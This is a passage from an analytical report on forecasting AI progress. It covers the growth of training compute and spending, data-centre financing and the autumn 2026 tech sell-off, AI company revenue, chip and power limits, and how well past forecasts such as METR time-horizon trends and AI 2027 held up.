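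Better judgement is the main answer to this argument. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result has in effect doubled the compute available for experiments that must run one after another. An accurate prediction of a result can make an experiment unnecessary, but models are improving more slowly at making such predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

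METR's assessment offers some evidence that experiments are not yet a severe constraint. METR found no sign that compute, data or a lack of new methods would block further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the supporting analysis.

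The lack of a bottleneck at a company that keeps adding chips is also little evidence of what would happen if it stopped. The experiments that find new methods need compute, and many methods become more valuable as training runs grow. If spending on compute levelled off, progress in methods would probably slow too, unless AI's judgement improved fast enough to compensate.

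## Can the spending behind these gains keep growing?

The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and developers can probably sustain that for another year or two. After five more years at that rate, a single run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which developers couldn't afford unless AI revenue also kept multiplying. If spending stayed at today's level, language models would still improve, but much more slowly. One simple model implies that tripling the time horizon would then take about two and a half years, compared with about seven months at the recent pace.

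### Level spending and growing spending

"Current investment" can mean spending that stays at today's level or spending that keeps growing at today's rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that compute gets 30% cheaper each year. To buy five times as much as the year before, a developer has to spend 3.5 times as much (5 × 0.7), which matches Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training costs have risen. A developer whose spending stays level gets only about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before (1/0.7).

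The table illustrates both cases for a training run that costs $1 billion today.

| Years from now | Compute if spending stays level | Compute if it grows fivefold a year | Cost of the run with fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5 | $3.5 billion |
| 3 | 2.9 | 125 | $43 billion |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3,125 | $525 billion |

Under the 2022 scaling law, five years of level spending would remove about a quarter of the reducible loss, and five years of fivefold growth would remove about 70%.

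A billion dollars per training run is a realistic starting point. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the price of renting one at around $2 an hour in spring 2026. If the chips work at 30% of their peak, a run of that size costs about $0.9 billion. The true cost is probably higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Newer models may have cost more.

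In the later rows of the table, the cost of a single run soon approaches what a whole company spends on compute in a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A single run would cost nearly that much three years from now.

### Longer runs, better chips and rising prices

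Longer training runs can slow the growth in spending for a while. Epoch AI finds that developers have trained their frontier models for about 1.4 times as long each year. A company that uses its chips for longer needs fewer of them, so fivefold growth in compute each year requires a cluster only 3.6 times as powerful. With chips 30% cheaper each year, the cluster's cost grows 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold over three years instead of 43-fold.

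Training runs will soon stop getting longer. A developer that waits can start with better chips and methods, so runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, training runs for frontier models will reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and developers would have to replace that third with more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

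Better chips would offset only part of the rise in training costs. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, slightly faster than in the table. At that rate, the $1 billion run would still cost about $38 billion after three years and $425 billion after five. New chips have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This makes models cheaper to serve and may also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since much of that training consists of the model writing out attempts.

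Compute had become about 30% cheaper each year, but in the four months before Todd wrote, its price rose by 30% as demand for coding agents grew faster than the supply of chips. Even if prices only held steady, fivefold yearly growth in compute would require fivefold yearly growth in spending, and the $1 billion run would cost $125 billion after three years.

### Who pays for the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from large technology companies, which build the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they had planned in January.

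Forecasts for 2027 have risen too. In July, Wall Street thought the total could top $1 trillion (The Daily Upside, *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, 2026). By the end of October, the industry expected $1.3 trillion (王, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, 2026). Even the higher forecast is only about 1.8 times the 2026 total, so spending on the whole buildout is growing about half as fast as the cost of the largest training runs.

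The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% of the total after about two and a half years and around 80% after five.

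Once they have used up that room, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

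The technology companies' capital spending now exceeds the cash their businesses generate. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. From January to September 2026, their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, 29% more than a year before, but their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. They cut share buybacks by 83%. If their cash flow grows by another 29% in 2027 and capital spending reaches $1.3 trillion, they will be roughly $370 billion short. 王 reports that S&P, a credit-rating agency, expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

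### Borrowing, and the autumn 2026 sell-off

Lenders have so far been willing to fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion was for chips. The chip company Broadcom guaranteed much of this debt because it profits when Anthropic installs more chips, and Google similarly backed loans for the data centres. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without a guarantee. They asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt, partly because other lenders would be repaid first.

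Epoch AI infers that a lack of financing is unlikely to be what first limits compute. The loans are good evidence that investors will bet on future AI revenue, but most of these loans depended on rich suppliers sharing the risk. The analysis also dates from August 2026, before investors became more nervous.

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and closed more than 10% below its October record. Nvidia fell 9.3%, and the seven largest technology companies together lost over $1 trillion in market value, according to Financial Express's *$1 trillion tech wipeout* (2026).

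The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports several reasons investors gave for the fall in tech stocks. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared the party would slow the construction of data centres, which many local communities oppose. Interest rates had risen in late summer, making it harder for smaller firms to borrow. Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to repay the enormous sums invested in it.

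Shares fell further at the firms that depend most on borrowed money. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%, and the price of insuring its debt against default rose to a record. Amazon and Alphabet fell by only about 2%. But large companies can also fall sharply. Alphabet had dropped over 12% on 29 October after reporting that more cash went out than came in. The sell-off makes it more expensive for the companies to raise money through new shares and loans just as they come to depend on them, though it isn't evidence about whether the next model will be better.

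### Revenue has grown as fast as the bills

Investors' patience depends largely on how fast AI revenue grows. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Period | Combined annualised revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | About threefold |
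| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | More than fourfold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 3.5-fold in under eight months |

These totals are somewhat higher than they would be under OpenAI's accounting, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Still, Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly. Its filing for its share sale shows $4.59 billion in 2025, about twelve times the 2024 figure, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

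Compute spending has grown no faster than this. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and revenue grows as fast, spending stays a constant share of revenue. If revenue growth fell to twofold a year, that share would grow 1.75-fold each year.

Revenue growth slowed in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). If sustained for a year, either rate would still more than quadruple revenue. But OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal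 projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, but OpenAI is counting on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027.

Anthropic can bear a slowdown much better than OpenAI can. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

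Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is far more than it earns. Of this, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could survive a bad year but not several.

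Whether revenue keeps multiplying depends on why it has grown. You and Bye describe bursts of growth that follow new abilities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold a year until coding agents became good enough for much wider use in late 2025. More bursts will follow if better models keep making new kinds of work possible, but growth will fade if it comes mainly from more people adopting what already exists, since fewer potential customers will remain. Either way, AI revenue can't keep tripling every year indefinitely, because it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

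### What revenue would justify the outlay?

A rough calculation shows how much growth the companies' existing investments depend on. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Chips age quickly, so if the owner wants to recover the initial investment within five years, each gigawatt has to earn about $8.5 billion a year, not counting interest.

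On the same assumptions, the roughly $730 billion that the four large companies plan to spend in 2026 has to bring in about $163 billion a year. Spending $1.3 trillion in 2027 would add about $290 billion, for a total of around $450 billion a year. Customers would have to pay more than that, since AI developers have costs besides compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If that ratio held for all AI developers, customers would have to pay about $770 billion a year.

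You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so it would have to grow two- to fourfold to pay for two years of construction. That would take about a year at the pace of 2024 to 2026, but three to five years at 30% a year, which is fast for a mature technology company. By then, many of the chips would be close to the end of their assumed life.

This illustration overstates the burden in one respect, because the companies also use their new data centres for ordinary cloud services and advertising, but it also leaves out interest and everything they built before 2026. Whatever the exact numbers, today's revenue is too low to justify the planned spending, but it could be high enough after another year or two of growth at the recent rate.

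### Chips, power and text

Chip supply already limits how much computing power companies can buy, however much money they have, and it will probably continue to do so through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Memory is in the shortest supply. It accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, and in April 2026 Samsung expected the shortage of AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026).

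Power and construction are more likely to limit growth from 2028. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to start now on the sites they want by the end of 2028. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk, The Korea Times reports. If the amount of compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, a 30% shortfall would delay the buildout by about five months.

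If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will also outgrow single data centres, and developers will have to spread them over several locations. They don't yet fill the largest sites, but those sites are growing more slowly. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that the largest site grows about 2.2-fold a year.

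Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre power as "set to continue through 2030". But its newsletter on the developers' share of world compute predicts that, within a few years, either their compute will grow more slowly or they will dominate the industry much more. The newsletter's argument is stronger for the later years because it addresses who would pay.

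The limit on training text has no comparable date. Under the 2022 scaling law, a developer that uses five times as much compute each year should train on about 2.4 times as much text each year, or about 80 times as much after five years. People don't write new text anywhere near that fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by having models generate their own data through practice in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already does this in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear where the extra data would come from in fields where a computer can't check the results.

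### What happens to progress if compute slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a simple way to estimate the effect. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at steady rates. It follows that:

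future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here is logarithmic. If compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon takes twice as long to double too.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Applied to those projections, the formula gives 2033 as the year when models would complete month-long tasks half the time, whereas the old trend implied 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

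The same formula can compare the two meanings of "current investment". With level spending, compute grows 1.43-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is 22% as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR has measured a doubling of the time horizon every 131 days since 2023. At 22% of that pace, the horizon would double about every 19 months, or grow 1.5-fold a year. Over five years it would become between eight and nine times as long, whereas the recent pace would make it more than 15,000 times as long. (This assumes that all research compute has grown as fast as the largest training runs.)

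Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods. More compute lengthened the time horizon by a similar factor in both families, as predicted, although the gains seemed to flatten for the largest models. They estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and don't regard the test as decisive.

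The model's greatest weakness is that it treats compute as the only limit on the search for better methods. If AI gets better at choosing experiments, a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress less than the formula implies. Time horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month doubling the forecast started from. Language models may therefore reach more milestones before compute growth slows, which would shorten the delays.

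The supply of compute would also keep growing if spending leveled off, because companies would add new chips to those they already own. Suppose chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year and spending on chips then stops rising, while performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. If no chips wear out, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and be nearly 13 times as large after five years. Developers could use this compute for larger training runs or to serve more users.

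Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods would cut the cost of a given piece of AI work by at least a factor of four each year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They assume that methods for running models would keep improving at the same pace with less new money behind them, which is doubtful over six years but much less so over one or two.

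## What did earlier forecasts get right, and where do the trends lead?

Forecasters who extended measured trends by a year have mostly come close on benchmark scores, although AI has improved faster than several forecasts predicted in mathematics and on long software tasks. They have been less accurate about effects outside the tests. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, while robotics and public concern about AI grew more slowly. If recent trends hold for another year, effective compute will grow roughly 15-fold, but that figure measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Well-informed people still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most intellectual work.

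### Two forecasts from 2023

A detailed 2023 forecast extended measured rates of improvement in language models to 2030, adjusting for likely slowdowns. It predicted that models would by then be superhuman at programming and hacking, and better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. Its guess was that they would also do several days' worth of human work before someone had to correct or restart them.

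Much of this happened about four years early. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026, including a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down and nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system that AI found and drafted fixes for. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were also too cautious. In 2023, their median forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028, but models reached that standard in 2025.

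*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) lists specific guesses for each year, based on the intuition of someone who worked in robotics, and gives each a 40–70% chance of coming true. A review after 15 months counted 13 guesses as true or mostly true, 6 as false or mostly false, and 3 as debatable. That 59% success rate is in line with the stated odds, though several of the successes were trivial. Of ten guesses about 2025, six came true, and three of those were non-trivial.

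The list's mistakes are more instructive than its correct predictions. It did not mention reasoning models, which appeared within a year and soon drove most of the progress. It predicted that models would keep learning after release, but two years later they still did not. Generated video improved more than the list predicted and robots improved less, even though robotics was the author's own field. Someone relying on the list would have known roughly how good models would become, but not what would make them better.

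### Month-long tasks

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended METR's trend, in which AI time horizons double every seven months, and expected AI to handle many month-long software tasks by about 2030. They put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2029.

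Progress has been much faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can complete week-long tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, a model released in September 2026, when Astra was, would have had a horizon of about 10 hours, a quarter of a 40-hour week. Two more doublings from a week would bring the horizon to a month, in spring 2027 at the recent pace or late 2027 at the old one. The change of tasks may explain some of the difference between forecast and outcome.

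Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had to revise a forecast of the same quantity within weeks. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. It succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and that she now expected more than 100.

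Her correction seems to have been too large. A working week is 40 hours, which equals her original 80th percentile and is well short of 100. The comparison is rough, because METR's new tasks are not the ones she had in mind. But she raised her forecast more than fourfold because of a very imprecise measurement.

### The bear case

*A Bear Case*, a forecast from early 2025, drew on recent releases and a theory of how language models work. It predicted that making models bigger would bring smaller and smaller gains, that reinforcement learning would not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check, and that models would not make discoveries on their own. It expected language models to remain useful tools into the 2030s, but said that if AI solved mathematics, its other predictions might fail too.

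The prediction about discoveries has fared worst. AI agents have proved major theorems, though the exception in the forecast arguably covers these. According to the forecast, software agents also break down once a program becomes complex enough, but in 2026 agents translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks.

It is harder to judge the prediction about bigger models, which was that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Both improvements were 12 points on the ECI, and the second took six months instead of 23. But the prediction was about much larger models, whereas GPT-5's gains came mainly from reasoning methods, which the forecast treated separately.

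The claim about hard-to-check work has held up best. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single round of tests can't show whether models are catching up with people on such tasks.

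### Scored forecasts

People remember a biased sample of individual forecasts, so surveys with questions fixed in advance are better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts.

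| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
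| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because it used an outdated starting value. Annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even from that base, the two- to threefold growth that many participants expected would have produced at most $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

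Cotra made the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her 2025 forecasts overestimated nearly every benchmark score and underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be only $17 billion. Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached her median by August.

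The survey does not show who is right about the long run. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. An important disagreement between them is over how much progress towards human-level AI benchmark gains reflect.

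The boldest well-known forecast has been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Lifland co-wrote, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, with coding benchmarks behind schedule and OpenAI's revenue slightly ahead. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to 70–90%.

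Since 2023, forecasts have tended to be too low for mathematics, long software tasks and revenue. They have been too high for robots and public concern, and have expected AI to take over its own development too soon. Even insiders were surprised in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

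### For and against extending the trends

The main argument for extending a trend is that new methods have tended to arrive when old ones stopped producing gains. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. While a method still turns more compute into better results, companies have little reason to risk switching to another. Once it stops working, they try the alternatives they already have, and progress resumes from roughly where it stopped. Something like this happened in 2025, when GPT-4.5 disappointed many people and reasoning models kept the trend going.

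The same essay estimates how long a bigger breakthrough might take if language models do reach a dead end. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. One common version puts the chance of waiting more than x further years at:

t / (t + x)

The last breakthrough on the scale of the transformer was nine years ago. The formula gives a 25% chance of another within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The essay concludes that even people who think language models can't reach human-level AI should not assume it is far away. But the formula also leaves a 50% chance that the next breakthrough will come after 2035, a very long wait for companies that borrow to build data centres. It is also a weak basis for a forecast, because it uses only the time since the last breakthrough and ignores everything else we know about the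 field.

The main argument against extrapolating these trends is that a trend continues only while its causes do. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) compares AI with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in its first three years and another fourfold in the next four. Anyone who extrapolated from the programme's progress in the mid-1960s would have predicted bases on the Moon and people on Mars. Then the budget share halved, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Much of the progress in language models has also come from rapidly growing spending, which can't keep multiplying unless revenue does too.

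The comparison with the Moon landings is limited because AI companies have customers, while the landings earned nothing. Carlini thinks that within five years, progress could plateau or AI could outperform experts at most intellectual work. He points out that nobody has found a physical law that limits language models the way physics limits hot-air balloons.

Past data can't show whether growth will level off, because growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. METR explains that it doesn't fit a levelling-off curve to time horizons because nothing has slowed yet, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown is therefore good evidence about the next few months but not about 2030. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but by November 2026 time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold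 growth a year.

Time horizons could start growing faster even if the causes of their growth stayed the same. Cotra points out that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did the pieces, and the project's total length would matter much less. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

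Company data suggest that progress on real work lags behind progress on benchmarks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of such tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on these longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's recent pace would imply nearly a fourfold increase over the same period. Naam, who looks at 80% reliability, finds much slower growth.

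### Three scenarios for one year

If training compute grows fivefold over the next year and better methods make it three times as efficient, effective compute will grow 15-fold (5 × 3).

If compute stays flat, effective compute will grow at most threefold, and probably less, because progress in methods also depends on compute. Flat compute is a harsher assumption than flat spending, which would still buy about 1.4 times as much compute.

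In the third scenario, compute grows fivefold in a year and AI's help makes methods advance twice as fast. Methods make two years of progress in one, so they improve ninefold (3 × 3) and effective compute grows 45-fold (5 × 9).

The threefold rate for methods is uncertain. In the MIT experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress, methods at a small, fixed scale improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. The last column of the table uses that slower rate.

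| Scenario for one year | Effective compute if methods normally improve 3-fold | If methods normally improve 1.35-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold | 15-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Compute stays flat | At most 3-fold | At most 1.35-fold |
| Compute grows fivefold and methods advance twice as fast | 45-fold | 9.1-fold |

At the lower rate, AI's help with research matters much less, because doubling a slow pace still leaves it slow. Most of the gain then comes from growth in compute. Genewein and colleagues use somewhat different inputs (1.5-fold for chips, 2.5-fold for investment and threefold for methods) and estimate about tenfold growth a year, which they call conservative.

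None of these numbers measures how many times more useful a model becomes. Under the 2022 scaling law, 3 times the effective compute removes about 16% of the reducible loss, 15 times removes 34%, and 45 times removes 44%. If 15-fold growth in effective compute produced the roughly sevenfold yearly growth in time horizons since 2023, and a power law relating the two continues to hold, then 3-fold growth in compute would lengthen the horizon 2.2-fold, and 45-fold growth would lengthen it about 15-fold.

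A horizon 15 times as long makes little difference to someone whose tasks take ten minutes, but it could help a great deal with projects that were slightly beyond what earlier models could do. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute adds new abilities at a steady rate, an exponential rate or something in between.

The third scenario also shows how unusual METR's finding at Anthropic is. If progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, 45-fold growth in effective compute would raise the pace to only 1.4 times the usual. Doubling the pace would require 225-fold growth (15 × 15). With compute still growing fivefold, methods would have to improve 45-fold in a year, which is hard to believe. More likely, scores on well-specified tasks can rise faster than effective compute alone would suggest.

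### What people expect now

Forecasts of "human-level AI" often differ because people mean different things by it. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

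Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses an easier standard he calls "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. In November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg. Few people could pass Hassabis's test, so Legg's milestone could arrive years earlier. Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which acknowledges that today's approach may instead reach its limits by the end of the decade.

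Lifland and colleagues forecast something narrower, which they call an Automated Coder. It exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model starts from how much AI speeds up coding today. If u is the speed-up and d is the time it takes for u − 1 to double, the time until the speed-up reaches a target U is:

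d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up now, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20-fold. The speed-up beyond 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so it would reach the target in May 2028. If AI sped up coding only 1.2-fold now, the upper end of METR's experimental estimate, the date would be about May 2029. METR thinks its experiment understated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's twofold speed-up but a doubling time of ten months, the date would be early 2030.

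The full forecasts combine several such methods and assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The medians are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile is 2070, so he sees a 10% chance of a later date than that. The dates also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier.

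Sceptics disagree partly about which methods will lead to AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. *A Bear Case* guessed in 2025 that the missing ideas would take 5 to 15 years to find.

Other sceptics doubt that test results carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues that forecasters should replace benchmark trends with records of what AI completes inside companies. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Even if these doubts are right, an Automated Coder could arrive by 2028, since a company could stop needing programmers while still relying on people to decide what to build.

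## What is a better piece of generated content worth?

A better piece of generated content is worth the extra amount a buyer would pay for it, which often has little to do with how many times better the model has become. When content is either right or wrong, an improvement is usually worth most when it lets buyers stop checking the results. Earlier improvements make checked work only a little cheaper, and much later ones have hardly any errors left to remove.

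### What a buyer would pay

Economists measure how much a buyer values something by willingness to pay, the most the buyer would give for it. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price. Suppose a café owner would pay up to $50 for a generated logo that costs $10. Her surplus is $40. If a new model's logos are worth $60 to her and still cost $10, her surplus rises to $50, so the improvement is worth $10 to her.

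Willingness to pay shows how much an improvement matters, which a preference vote does not. The café owner might pay an extra dollar for slightly neater logos and an extra $100 for logos that bring in customers. The second improvement would be worth 100 times as much to her, even if both sets of logos won 60% of votes against the old ones.

The surplus of $40 overstates what she gains from AI if she could get a logo some other way. If a designer would make an equally good one for $30, she would pay at most $30 for the generated logo, and buying it for $10 saves her $20. For many buyers the next best alternative is now an older or cheaper model, so they gain less from a new one.

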